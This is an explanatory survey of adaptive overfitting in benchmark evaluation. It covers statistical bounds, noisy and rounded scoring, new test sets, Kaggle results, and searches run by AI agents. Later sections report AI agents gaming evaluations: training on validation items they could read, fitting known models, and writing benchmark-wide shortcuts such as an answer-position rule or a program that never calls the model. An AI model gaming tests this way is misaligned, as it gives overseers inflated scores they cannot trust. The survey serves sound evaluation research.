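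The number of possible answers matters for a similar reason. A blind guess among m equally likely answers has a true score of 1/m. When m is large, measured scores vary little around this low value, so an attacker gains less from chance. Feldman and colleagues proved that the overfitting gap is at most on the order of √(k/(mn)), ignoring logarithms, as long as k stays below about n/m. Their efficient attack reached only √(k/(m²n)), so it remained unclear whether an attacker facing ten times as many possible answers would need ten times or a hundred times as many queries to overfit by the same amount.

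*Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) settled the question with an efficient attack that matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. For n questions with m possible answers each, the number of queries needed to reach a given gap grows in proportion to m. With a single query, the attacker gives answer 1 to every question, keeps that list if it scores at least 1/m, and otherwise gives answer 2 to every question. With more queries, the attacker divides the questions into groups and does much the same in each. Once the number of queries, k, exceeds about n/m, the possible gap is of the order of k/n, and adding more possible answers no longer reduces it. For 500 questions with ten possible answers each, this change comes at around 50 queries.

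These results are for an attacker who knows nothing about the questions. Feldman and colleagues suggest treating n in practice as the number of hard items and m as the number of answers that remain plausible for each. If a good classifier narrows an ImageNet photo to two likely labels, the problem is nearly binary for that photo, even though the benchmark has 1,000 classes.

The same reasoning applies to a software-repair pipeline that routes each task to one of two prompts, where m is 2 however many patches are possible. But if the prompts' outcomes differ on only 100 of the 500 tasks, perfect routing can score at most 10 percentage points higher than coin-flip routing.

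### Comparison with a baseline

Often the team mainly wants to know whether the winner is better than the pipeline it started from. To find out, the team can run both pipelines on the same 500 tasks and compare the results task by task. This takes far fewer tasks than comparing a separate interval for each pipeline, because tasks that both pipelines pass or both fail don't affect the difference between their scores.

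Suppose the two pipelines differ on 50 tasks. If the winner were no better than the baseline, it would have at most a 50% chance of winning each of those tasks, and at most a 0.0045% chance of winning 39 or more. Multiplying by the 550 candidates the search could have reached gives 2.5%, which is below the 5% limit. With 38 wins, the product is 8.4%, so the winner needs at least 39. A result of 39 to 11 is a net gain of 28 tasks, or 5.6 points. Comparing the two scores through separate Hoeffding margins would require a difference of about 16 points.

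The advantage shrinks as the pipelines become less alike. If they differ on 200 tasks, the winner must do better on about 127 of them, a gain of almost 11 points. The test also shows only that the winner is better, not by how much. The simplest way to keep the calculation valid is to fix the baseline before the first query.

### Related tasks count for less

In the budget formula, n is the number of independent tasks. For related tasks, such as those from one code repository, survey statisticians have a standard correction. With g tasks in each group and a correlation of r between the results of two tasks in one group, the effective number is

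effective n = n / (1 + (g − 1) · r).

If a set has 500 tasks, 20 from each of 25 repositories, and r is 0.05, the effective number of tasks is 256, and the budget at a 10-point margin drops from 9 bits to 2. If r is 0.2, the effective number is 104, which is too few to certify even one fixed candidate to within 10 points. The team can estimate r from results on its search set.

This correction adjusts the variance and doesn't by itself give a strict guarantee. To get one, the team has to count repositories instead of tasks, so n is 25 and the margin for one fixed candidate is 27 points. The effective sample size shrinks only if the team wants to predict performance on new repositories. If future tasks will come from the same 25 repositories in the same proportions, and the team drew its tasks independently within each, n is the full 500.

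### Repeated runs add no new tasks

A pipeline built on a language model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but not the noise from which tasks the team happened to sample. If a pipeline has a 90% chance of passing each task in one half of the task population and a 10% chance in the other half, its score on 500 randomly sampled tasks has a standard deviation of 2.24 points with one run per task, 1.84 with ten, and 1.79 with unlimited runs. The 5,000 results from ten runs per task are therefore only as precise as single runs on about 740 tasks.

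Repeated runs can also use up the bit budget faster. The average of ten runs on 500 tasks has 5,001 possible values, or 12.3 bits, but only 9.1 bits are available. If a team shows the search this exact average, it has no 10-point guarantee for the next candidate. Rounding the average to the nearest fifth of a point restores the guarantee, because the 501 values that remain possible fit within the budget.

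### When noisy answers beat splitting the set

In a long enough search, adding calibrated noise to the scores beats scoring each candidate on a fresh part of the set, but how long the search must be depends on the constants. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) notes that, in the worst case, exact averages guarantee no more than a fresh sample for every query, so they never gain this advantage.

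Rogers and colleagues derived some of the tightest bounds for normally distributed noise. In their theorem, the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for splitting, so which method gives the narrower margin depends only on the number of queries. At 95% confidence, noise overtakes splitting at about 190 queries. At that point, either method requires about 84,000 tasks for a 10-point margin and 340,000 for 5 points. (The theorem as printed puts the crossover at about 70 queries and 28,000 tasks, but its noise term is half of what the stated noise variance implies. The figures here use the full term.)

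For 200 queries on 50,000 items, this bound gives a margin of 13.2 points, compared with 13.4 for splitting and 15 for the formula of Jung and colleagues. The bound becomes much weaker at higher confidence levels, because part of the margin grows with 1/√d, where d is the failure probability.

Simple rounding is harder to beat by adding noise. If the team rounds every score to the nearest 2.5 points and counts the possible transcripts, 190 queries at a 10-point margin require about 46,000 tasks. Adding noise becomes better than rounding only somewhere between 650 and 700 queries, which require about 160,000 tasks. Later comparisons use sets at least this large. *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (2024) compares methods at a 10-point margin on datasets that grow from 500,000 to 1.5 million items. A pipeline team with a few thousand tasks will usually get a better guarantee by rounding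 scores than by adding noise to them.

### Confidence intervals that widen only when a check fails

All these bounds charge every search for the worst one possible. Rogers and colleagues designed Guess and Check so that the cost depends mostly on what the search does. It works as follows:

1. Divide the held-out tasks at random into a guess part and a check part.
2. For each candidate, use the guess part to produce a score and a margin, by any method.
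3. Score the candidate on the check part and compute a margin for that score that allows for all the transcripts possible so far.
4. If the two scores differ by no more than the guessed margin minus the check margin, release the guess.
5. Otherwise, release the check score in rounded form with the guessed margin, and use wider check margins from then on.

The candidate's true score is within the check margin of the check score, and a guess passes only if it is close enough to the check score to stay valid despite that error. The only feedback to the search is that the guess passed, so a long run of good guesses adds little to the number of possible transcripts. Unlike Thresholdout, the method doesn't require a query limit set in advance, because it assigns each successive query a smaller share of the failure probability.

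Suppose a team divides 5,000 tasks in half and gives every guess a 10-point margin. If no guess has failed by the 200th query, Hoeffding's inequality gives a check margin of 5.5 points, so the guess passes if it is within 4.5 points of the check score. If one guess failed at query 100, the check margin is 7.1 points, and the guess must be within 2.9 points of the check score to pass.

Rogers and colleagues tested this on simulated data with up to 40,000 queries. On sets of at least 2,000 items, Guess and Check using noisy scores as its guesses answered more queries than the better of splitting and rounding. It also answered roughly 100 times as many as their best worst-case bound allowed. When Thresholdout supplied the guesses, it answered nearly 100 times more again on sets of at least 8,000 items.

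In another run, on 30,000 items, the guessed margin started at 6 points and rose by 40% after each failed check, to a maximum of 17. Only four of the 40,000 checks failed. The certified margins were almost always within a factor of two of the actual errors, which the researchers could calculate because they had generated the data.

The simulated search was a fairly easy test, however. Most of its queries were random and ignored earlier answers. The difficult adaptive queries came only at query numbers that were perfect squares, so there were at most 200 of them in 40,000. The researchers also tuned each method's settings to this pattern. The intervals are valid for any search, but a search that builds every candidate on the previous answers could fail checks much sooner and end up with wider margins. Small sets are also a problem. With 500 tasks split in half, the check margin is already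 9.7 points at the first query, so a guess with a 10-point margin has to match the check score almost exactly.

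## How much overfitting do searches by people and by AI agents produce?

Worst-case guarantees and deliberate attacks don't predict how much an ordinary search overfits, because its candidates are meant to solve the task and mostly resemble one another. Researchers have measured overfitting in ordinary searches by building new test sets for old benchmarks, and by comparing the scores that guided a search with scores kept hidden until it ended. The earliest evidence comes from searches run by people.

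### New photographs for two old benchmarks

CIFAR-10, like ImageNet, is a set of labelled photographs on which researchers compare image classifiers. By 2019 researchers had competed on both for almost ten years. They could download the test photos with their labels, and many tuned their training settings directly on the test score. (For ImageNet, most papers used the official validation set as their test set.)

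In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked how much of the progress carried over to new photos. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the collection that had supplied the originals, and two graduate students stood in for the original labellers. For ImageNet, they gathered photos uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same years as the originals, had crowdworkers pick out those that showed each class, and kept 10,000. They then scored published models from a decade of research on the old and new sets. Every model was less accurate on the new sets, as these examples show (in percent).

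| Benchmark | Model | Original set | New set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

The drop has three possible parts:

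original score − new score = overfitting gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The distribution gap is the accuracy a model loses because the new photos come from a slightly different, harder distribution. Sampling error is the chance variation in accuracy that depends on which new photos were drawn. With 10,000 images, it is at most about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence, far too little to explain the ImageNet drops.

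A single model's lower score on a new test set could come from overfitting to the old set or from harder photos in the new one. Comparing earlier and later models can separate the two causes, because later models follow more rounds of tuning on the same test set. If that tuning had produced overfitting, later models would have larger overfitting gaps, and a one-point gain on the old set would correspond to a gain of less than one point on the new one. Recht and colleagues instead found that a one-point gain on the old set corresponded to a gain of 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.11 on the new ImageNet set, and that the ranking of the models hardly changed.

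They also showed how easily harder photos could cause a drop of this size. From the same pool of Flickr photos, they built three ImageNet test sets that differed in how many crowdworkers had accepted each photo. On the set that matched the original acceptance rates most closely, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. On a set that excluded photos accepted by fewer than 70% of crowdworkers, it fell by 3.2 points, and on a set of the most widely accepted photos, it rose by 2.1. Average accuracy therefore differed by about 14 points between the first and last sets, although the photos in all three were correctly labelled.

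A slope above 1 is weaker evidence against overfitting than it appears, because scores near 100% have little room to drop. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that corrects for this, though they don't present it as the true explanation. It gives each classifier a skill and each photo a difficulty, both on the scale of a normal distribution. If the new photos are harder by a constant amount, every classifier's score shifts by the same distance on that scale. On CIFAR-10, applying the shift for random features to the best classifier predicts a drop from 98.4% to 95.5%, which matches its actual score. On ImageNet, applying AlexNet's shift predicts 73.7% for the best classifier, which scored 72.2%. The 1.5-point gap could be extra overfitting in the newer classifier, but sampling error or a wider spread of difficulty could also explain it.

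Recht and colleagues note that their method can't detect overfitting if tuning on the test set inflated every model's score by the same amount, because that would not change the slopes or rankings. Detecting it would require old and new items drawn from exactly the same distribution.

### The Kaggle record

The public and private parts of a Kaggle competition's test set come from one shuffled pool, so they have the same distribution. A public score that is systematically better than the private one is therefore a sign of overfitting.

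Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores across 120 competitions that differed in subject, scoring rule and type of model, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The Photo Quality contest that Blum and Hardt replayed is consistent with this. Its leading entries did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones.

Entrants also had reasons to avoid overfitting. Kaggle limited their submissions and ranked them on the private score, so overfitting to the public score hurt their final rank. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes an example from a Kaggle contest with nearly 2,000 participants on detecting the Higgs boson in particle-collision data. Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise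 its public score. Across a range of settings, the public score had a sharp peak that the private score lacked.

Other reports show that overfitting recurs but don't measure how often. *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on Kaggle competitions, found that submissions sometimes overfit the public leaderboard, so it scores agents against the private one. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) identifies the competitions with the largest average differences between public and private scores, but an average over all submissions can't separate overfitting from a harder private set. Overfitting should increase as entrants tune, whereas a harder set lowers scores even for careful entrants.

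Small private sets also make overfitting harder to measure. *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a benchmark for ranking search results, retested the leaderboard's entries on 45 private queries, whereas the public set had 5,793. The public leader's expected rank on the private queries was third or fourth, depending on the metric. Because a leader can only move down, random variation in scores on 45 queries would lower its expected rank even if nobody had overfitted.

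### Why people overfitted so little

The amount of overfitting depends largely on the size of the test set. If researchers tested 1,000 independent classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 76%, on ImageNet's 50,000 photos, the highest score would exceed its classifier's true accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average. For classifiers with a true accuracy of 95% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photos, the average gap would be 0.7 points. These calculations cover selection among fixed candidates, and adaptive tuning can cause more overfitting. But a search that mostly keeps whatever scored best can gain little from chance on sets this large.

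Similarity between models lowers these figures further. The 0.6 points fall to 0.4 at the correlation implied by Mania and colleagues' data for ImageNet classifiers. Recht and colleagues also found that the neural networks they tested on CIFAR-10 shared many errors. They add that ordinary practice produces only models trained by standard methods on a fixed training set, which may leave few distinct candidates to choose from. Similarity probably helped limit overfitting, but even without it, the test sets were large enough to keep selection luck below one point.

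Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt explain the record by how analysts behave. Their "natural analysts" have either a recency bias, so old answers lose influence, or an anchoring bias, so new answers move them less and less. An adversary instead combines every past answer with equal care, as in the voting attack. The guarantees for natural analysts lie between those for fixed candidates and those for adversaries. These biases plausibly describe a research field, but neither the new photo sets nor the Kaggle comparison can test this explanation, because neither includes data on how researchers used their past results.

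In 2021, Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang proposed measuring how many bits it takes to describe a model to an "informed but unbiased" referee. The referee knows the field but has learned nothing that could have leaked from the test set. The shorter the description, the less information from the test photos the model can contain. A researcher may have seen hundreds of test scores, but the final recipe is often a short list of familiar choices. If it can be described in 400 bits, the description-length theorem gives a 95% margin of 5.3 points on ImageNet's 50,000 photos, however long the search was.

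With human researchers, the referee is imaginary because people can't deliberately forget a decade of published ImageNet results. An AI agent starts each run with only the information from its training and prompt, so researchers can try the experiment.

### AI agents with hidden validation sets

Bertran and colleagues had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus do machine-learning research on eight datasets, covering tables, photographs, text, image generation and the scoring of chatbot answers. An explorer agent rewrote a training script, trained a model, received the model's validation score and tried again, for up to several hundred rounds. The validation items were not in its workspace. It was given neutral instructions to try a range of approaches and judge them by the metric.

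Validation scores and scores on a hidden holdout stayed close together on all eight datasets. The researchers then tested how much the explorer had needed to learn. At each checkpoint with a new best validation score, a second agent compressed the explorer's strategy into at most 32 tokens, or about two dozen words. A fresh agent then built a model using only this message and the training data. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, its model came within 5% of the explorer's validation score. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the message left out important details. Doubling the message's length to 64 tokens didn't reduce the number of failures.

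For one language model, the explorer had made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. A 16-token message still preserved the model's performance, because it contained a few terms for the architecture and the optimizer, and the receiving agent could fill in the rest from usual practice. An 8-token message left out the batch size and two design details, and performance fell sharply.

The 5% tolerance makes the result less impressive on some datasets. Bertran and colleagues also ran the receiving agent with an empty message. It reached 91.1% accuracy on a sentiment-analysis dataset, where the explorers in the one-bit condition finished at 94.3%, a relative difference of 3.5%. On a census dataset, the figures were 79.2% and 81.9%, a relative difference of 3.4%. Both differences are within the tolerance, so an agent told nothing about the strategy would have passed at the last checkpoint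 on either dataset. The test was much stricter on a synthetic gene-expression dataset, where the receiving agent reached 61.8% with an empty message and the search reached 74.9%.

In the one-bit condition, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. Over three runs per dataset, it did as well on the holdout as the explorer that saw full scores, or slightly better. On the five classification datasets, the final validation scores were within 1.9 points of the holdout scores. This supports the idea, which Recht and colleagues take from Blum and Hardt, that human researchers in effect follow the Ladder. The agents didn't need the finer detail in the scores, though they may still have used it when they had it.

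It is hard to tell how much of the good agreement is due to short strategies, because every validation set in these runs was large. The sets held 5,000 to 50,000 items, apart from a text corpus of five million tokens. With 5,000 items and true accuracies of 94%, picking the best of 300 independent models inflates the score by about one point. Even the blind voting attack, with 300 queries on 5,000 yes/no questions, would gain only 5.5 points. So neutral agents would probably have shown little overfitting here even if their strategies had taken pages to describe.

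The comparison with the holdout also can't detect overfitting that the agents inherited from earlier research. For most of the datasets, Bertran and colleagues split a public benchmark's evaluation items in half to make the validation set and the holdout. Human researchers had already tuned on some of those items for years, and the agents had probably read their papers during training. A recipe overfitted to the whole public set would score equally well on both halves. The new photo sets suggest that any inherited overfitting is small for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and there can't be any on the synthetic dataset.

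### Agents that could read the validation items

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the same kind of agent overfit. They put the validation items and labels in its workspace and told it that its only goal was to maximise the validation score. For five of the eight datasets, they also made overfitting easier by shrinking the validation set, in the most extreme cases to 200 photos for CIFAR-10 and 500 for ImageNet. On two of those five, they corrupted some of the labels as well.

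At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score, in relative terms. The agents had trained on the validation items. Some mixed them into the training data, some fine-tuned a finished model on them, and some switched to training on nothing else. This is a much more direct route to overfitting than gradual selection, which is the concern when the validation set is hidden, and it is possible only if the agents can read the items.

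On three datasets, the researchers changed only the agents' instructions and access, and kept the validation sets at their full size of 5,000 items or more. The agents trained on the validation data there too, so a large validation set doesn't prevent this when the agents can read it. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have done the same under neutral instructions, because agents with full access were always told to maximise the score.

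### Prompt compression as a test for overfitting

The compressed messages can also be used to detect overfitting. If a score depends on having trained on the validation items, a fresh agent that has only a short message and the training data can't reproduce it. Bertran and colleagues tested this by flagging a checkpoint if the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than that of the model rebuilt from a 128-token message. This rule caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

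The perfect detection rate follows partly from the thresholds. If the rebuilt model's validation score matches the explorer's holdout score, any checkpoint with a 10% gap exceeds the 5% limit. The informative finding is that the rebuilt models tracked the holdout score, with few false alarms. A team with a sealed test set can measure the gap directly, without compression. Compression is useful when there are no fresh tasks to spare, because it compares two scores on the same validation set.

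It only catches large gaps, though. A checkpoint with a validation score of 94% counts as overfitted only if its holdout score is below 85.5%, so a search that gained five points by luck would not be flagged. Gains from luck can also survive compression. Naming one of 200 candidates takes fewer than 8 bits, less than a single token can carry. Suppose the winning pipeline differs from the other candidates only in a temperature and a retry limit that happened to suit the 500 validation tasks. A short message can state both settings exactly, and the rebuilt pipeline will pass mostly the same tasks. It could then keep almost all of the inflation, which averages 6.1 points for the best of 200 independent candidates.

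The formal guarantee for the rebuilt model is too loose to solve this problem on small sets. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token message gives a 95% margin of 20 points on 5,000 validation items and 6 points on 50,000. The true margin is presumably much narrower, but Bertran and colleagues leave proving that as an open problem.

### Automated searches over settings and programs

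Overfitting by automated search was a known problem before language models. In hyperparameter optimisation, an algorithm tries different training settings and keeps those with the best validation score. Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot warned in 2010 that the resulting overfitting can be as large as the differences between the learning algorithms being compared. Lennart Schneider, Bernd Bischl and Matthias Feurer reanalysed many such searches in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). According to a summary by Bertran and colleagues, overfitting in these searches was common and usually mild, but sometimes severe enough that the chosen settings generalised worse than the defaults or the first settings tried.

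A search over whole programs gave a similarly mild result. In *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote and revised programs that prepare a table of data and train a classifier on it. These programs, called "pipelines" in the paper, don't call a language model themselves. Each run produced 100 candidates. The language model received a rough description of the data, the parent program, validation scores and error messages, but not the data or the dataset's name. The benchmark had 68 classification tasks, with between 100 and 4.9 million rows each.

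Kitharidis and colleagues compared the first program of each search run with the final one. Among the 611 pairs in which the first program worked, the median gain was 3.21 points on the validation data and 2.95 points, roughly a twelfth less, on the test data. The validation score improved in 609 pairs and the test score in 586. The researchers describe these results as consistent with mild selection overfitting.

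That fraction is probably too low, because the test data were not fully separate from the data used to choose the program. The benchmark divides each dataset into ten parts and uses each part once for testing and nine times for training. In each of the ten rounds, the search set aside a fifth of the training rows for validation, and it chose one program by its average validation score over all ten. A row used for testing in one round could therefore influence the choice of program through validation in another. If the researchers drew the validation rows independently each time, this happened to about 87% of the rows, even though the search never used a test score. The published figures also pool datasets of all sizes, so they can't show whether the search overfitted more on the smallest ones, which had as few as 18 validation rows per round.

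### A search that learned nothing general

The clearest failure comes from a search for a smaller benchmark. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) aimed to estimate how well AI models operate a computer without running all 107 tasks of the OSWorld2 benchmark. A coding agent was asked to invent methods that choose 32 of the tasks and predict a model's full score from them. The agent worked with the results of six models. Validation fitted each method to five of them and measured its error on the one left out. A seventh model, whose results the agent never received, served as the test.

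Across 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The test error, measured on a new model, went from 3.90 to 4.00, so the last method was no better there than the first.

The benchmark had 107 tasks, but the validation set here was only six models. The researchers predicted two kinds of score for each model, so each validation error averaged just twelve numbers. There are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 of the 107 tasks, even before counting the ways to turn their results into a prediction. An error of 0.01 points is hard to reach in 34 attempts by luck or by seeing only one error figure per attempt. However, the agent had the six models' results while developing its methods, so it could probably fit them much more directly. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that repeated selection on the validation errors overfitted these six models. Their test used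 a single model, which is enough to show that the 2.4-point improvement did not carry over, but not enough to tell whether the method got slightly worse.

Overfitting can also hinder the search itself, as well as inflate the final score. Many research agents keep a tree of partial solutions and use validation scores to decide which branch to extend. *ScienceFlow* (2026), in a survey of agents tested on MLE-bench, cites a 2025 analysis which found that a gap between validation and test scores could misdirect such searches. The analysis also found that more sophisticated search strategies helped only marginally with one widely used set of editing operations, but it attributed this mainly to the operations, so the gap is at most part of the reason.

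### What separates the mild cases from the severe ones

| Search | Validation set | Candidates | What the search could read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 10,000 and 50,000 photos | About ten years of models | Photos, labels, scores | No sign that overfitting grew |
| Research agents, neutral instructions | 5,000 items or more | Up to several hundred per run | Scores | Validation and holdout scores stayed close |
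| Research agents told to maximise | 200 to 5,000 items, and one text corpus | 15 or more per run | Items, labels, scores | Gap above 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints |
| Evolved programs for tabular data | 18 to about 880,000 rows per round | 100 per run | Scores, error messages | Median gain 3.21 on validation, 2.95 on test |
| Task-selection methods | 6 models | 34 | Validation errors and, it seems, the six models' results | Validation error fell to 0.01, test error stayed near 4 |

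The number of candidates explains very little of the difference in overfitting between searches. The search with the fewest candidates overfit most completely, while agents that tried several hundred had almost no overfitting. This is consistent with the winner's curse, which grows only slowly as a search adds candidates.

The size of the validation set explains more of the overfitting. In the loops of Hu and Tang, which used 16 validation items, final validation accuracy was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. A score near 50% on 16 items has a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so picking the best of four independent candidates would inflate it by 13 points on average, and picking the best of sixteen by 22. Selection alone can therefore produce gaps of that size, without any clever use of the feedback. With 5,000 items, the same calculation gives less than 2 points, which is about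 what the neutral agents showed.

Access to the items allowed the research agents to train on the validation data, and it probably allowed the task-selection agent to fit six known models. But people also had the test photos and labels of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for years, and the new test sets show no growing gap. Those researchers don't train on test photos, and results obtained that way would be worthless to readers. The agents that overfitted had been told to maximise a number whatever the consequences. Access seems to make overfitting possible, while instructions and conventions determine whether it happens, but no experiment here varied access separately from instructions and conventions.

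None of these studies covers the typical pipeline search well. Such a search has a few hundred validation tasks, keeps their contents hidden, tries dozens or hundreds of related candidates, and instructs its agent simply to do better. With 100 independent candidates whose true scores are near 50% on 300 tasks, selection alone inflates the best score by about 7 points, and it would do so by less if the candidates were similar. It is unknown whether an AI agent adds to this inflation by reasoning about the scores, because the main runs of Bertran and colleagues used too many validation items for the effect to show. Repeating those runs with 200 or 500 items, while keeping the contents hidden and the instructions neutral as before, would answer the question directly.

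## Can a pipeline pass a sound held-out test by exploiting the benchmark?

A pipeline can pass a sound held-out test by exploiting the benchmark, because the guarantees limit only the gap between its empirical score and its true score, which is an average over tasks from one distribution. If a benchmark's designers left the same regularity in all its tasks, that regularity is part of the distribution, and a pipeline that exploits it gets a high true score. Its held-out score correctly predicts how it will do on further tasks of the same kind, but a bound on the overfitting gap does not show whether it does the task the designers had in mind.

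### A rule that holds in every split

Suppose a benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions with five options, and the last option happens to be right 70% of the time in the search set, the validation set and the sealed test set. The baseline pipeline works out the answer to 40% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, so its true score is 40 + 60 × 0.2 = 52%. The search then finds a version that picks the last option whenever it can't work out the answer. If the last option is also right 70% of the time on those questions, the new version's true score is 40 + 60 × 0.7 = 82%.

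A sealed test of 500 questions will confirm the 82% to within a couple of points. The rule takes only a few bits to describe, so the description-length bound is tight. The rule also doesn't depend on any single question, so a differentially private search could find it too. But the new version loses the whole 30-point gain and scores 52% again on an exam that spreads the right answers evenly over the five positions.

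Splitting the score by the position of the correct answer would expose the rule. The new version gets 100% of the questions whose answer is the last option and 40% of the others, while the baseline gets 52% of each group. But someone has to suspect that position matters before they would split the score this way.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, call such a rule a benchmark-wide shortcut. A task-specific shortcut would be to recognise one question by its ID and open the document known to contain the answer. Held-out tasks expose task-specific shortcuts, because the ID never comes up again. This may be what happened in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), which split the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. Searches had produced clear gains when the researchers scored pipelines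 on the same tasks that guided the tuning, but there was no significant gain on the 34 test tasks. (With so few tasks, a modest real improvement could also have gone unnoticed.)

### Splitting a gain into three parts

*Harness-Delta Attribution* offers a way to estimate how much of a search's gain comes from exploits. Its researchers take the baseline and the winning pipeline and build two more pipelines for comparison:

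- The scaled baseline is the original pipeline with as much computation as the winner uses. If the winner makes ten times as many model calls per task, the researchers might run the baseline ten times and take a majority vote.
- The neutralised winner is the winning pipeline with every detected exploit disabled and the rest left intact.

Writing S for a pipeline's score on the search set, the three parts are

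exploits = S(winner) − S(neutralised winner)

extra computation = S(scaled baseline) − S(baseline)

remainder = S(neutralised winner) − S(scaled baseline).

The parts add up to the total gain. The paper calls the first part "overfitting", although many of these exploits work throughout a benchmark, so they leave no overfitting gap.

In one software-repair search, the winning pipeline solved 13 more of the 48 search tasks than the baseline. It included a rule that warned the model whenever its patch grew beyond a few lines, because the repairs in the search set tended to be short. Disabling the rule reduced the gain by three tasks. The winning pipeline also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the baseline, and giving the baseline a third attempt at each task to match the extra calls accounted for another three. The remaining seven came from changes such as telling the model when an edit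 had not altered any file, which should help with repairs of any length.

The researchers applied the method to 25 combinations of search method, benchmark and model. The three search methods were Meta-Harness, which rewrites control code; SkillOpt, which edits only a file of instructions; and AHE, which edits prompts, tools and memory. The gain was statistically significant in 21 of the 25 combinations. In those 21, exploits accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. Together, they accounted for more than half of the gain in 14 combinations. The result is uneven across benchmarks when the paper's figures are averaged for each one.

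| Benchmark | Settings with a significant gain | Exploits | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative association) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

Thirteen of the 21 settings used the two benchmarks with strong regularities, so the overall 54% largely reflects that choice and would be a poor estimate for a software-repair search. On CREATE, asking a model twenty times isn't an exploit, because it may also help on new tasks, but a team could have gotten that gain without running a search.

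### Exploits that held-out tasks did not expose

In ALFWorld, an agent moves through a text-based house and does chores such as heating a potato and putting it on the table. Meta-Harness used Claude Opus 4.8 to write pipelines for five smaller models, and all five reached 100% on the 50 search games. For the smallest model, the code grew from 66 lines to 503 and no longer called the model. The finished program looks up where each kind of object is usually found and follows a fixed sequence of steps for each chore.

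This program succeeded in 93.3% of 120 held-out games. The researchers deliberately made those games different, and 95 of them involved a type of chore or a room missing from the search set. Held-out gains on ALFWorld were generally large and close to the search-set gains, but the tuned pipeline for the largest of the five models did worse than its baseline on the held-out games.

The program also works on the held-out games because every game runs in the same simulator, with the same objects and rules. The researchers also suspect that Opus 4.8 already knew this well-known benchmark and wrote that knowledge into the code. For example, the program includes steps for cooling things in the fridge, even though none of the games used in the search involved cooling. That alone is weak evidence, since the model could also have chosen the fridge by common sense.

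The program is an exploit if the ALFWorld games are meant to test how well a small language model plans in an unfamiliar house. The model never ran, so the score is no evidence of its planning. If a team only wants to finish the games cheaply, the program is excellent and not an exploit.

LiveMath has a pattern much like the one in the invented example. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved, and this option is the right answer all 21 times. All three search methods found the pattern. One wrote it into code, one into its instruction file and one into a prompt. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) prints an instruction file from a separate study with much the same rule.

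The option also appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is right every time. The smallest model's tuned pipeline answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71, or 31%. Picking this option wherever it appears would score 60% on the search set and 43% on the test set. The held-out score would therefore have been less inflated than the search score, but most of the inflation would have remained.

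Choosing the winner on a validation set didn't solve the problem. In 16 settings, the researchers gave Meta-Harness each candidate's overall validation score but not the individual tasks. They then compared the held-out scores of the candidate with the best search score and the one with the best validation score. Selecting on validation raised the held-out score in 10 settings and lowered it in 6. The average improvement was 8.0 points on ALFWorld, 8.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.8 on LiveMath, whose validation questions contain the same option that gives away the answer. In 14 settings, the held-out gain was still smaller than the original search-set gain.

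That last comparison is harsh, because selection inflates the search-set score even without exploits. The validation sets were also small, so some of the six losses may be noise. LiveMath's had 18 questions, so one answer moved the score by 5.6 points.

The method can only disable exploits that someone detects. An AI agent audits the winner's code, prompts and execution records, and a person reviews which mechanisms it disables and how it matches the computation. Anything they miss, or can't separate from useful code, stays in the neutralised winner. The exploit share is therefore a lower bound on exploitation, and the remainder is an upper bound on real improvement. In two of the SWE-bench settings, the method assigned the entire gain to the remainder, yet the tuned pipelines did worse than their baselines on held-out tasks. Selection luck could explain their gains, which were only four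 and six tasks out of 48, and it leaves nothing in the code for an auditor to find. The paper's significance test doesn't rule out luck either, because it treats the winner as if the researchers had fixed it in advance.

### Programs that recognise the test

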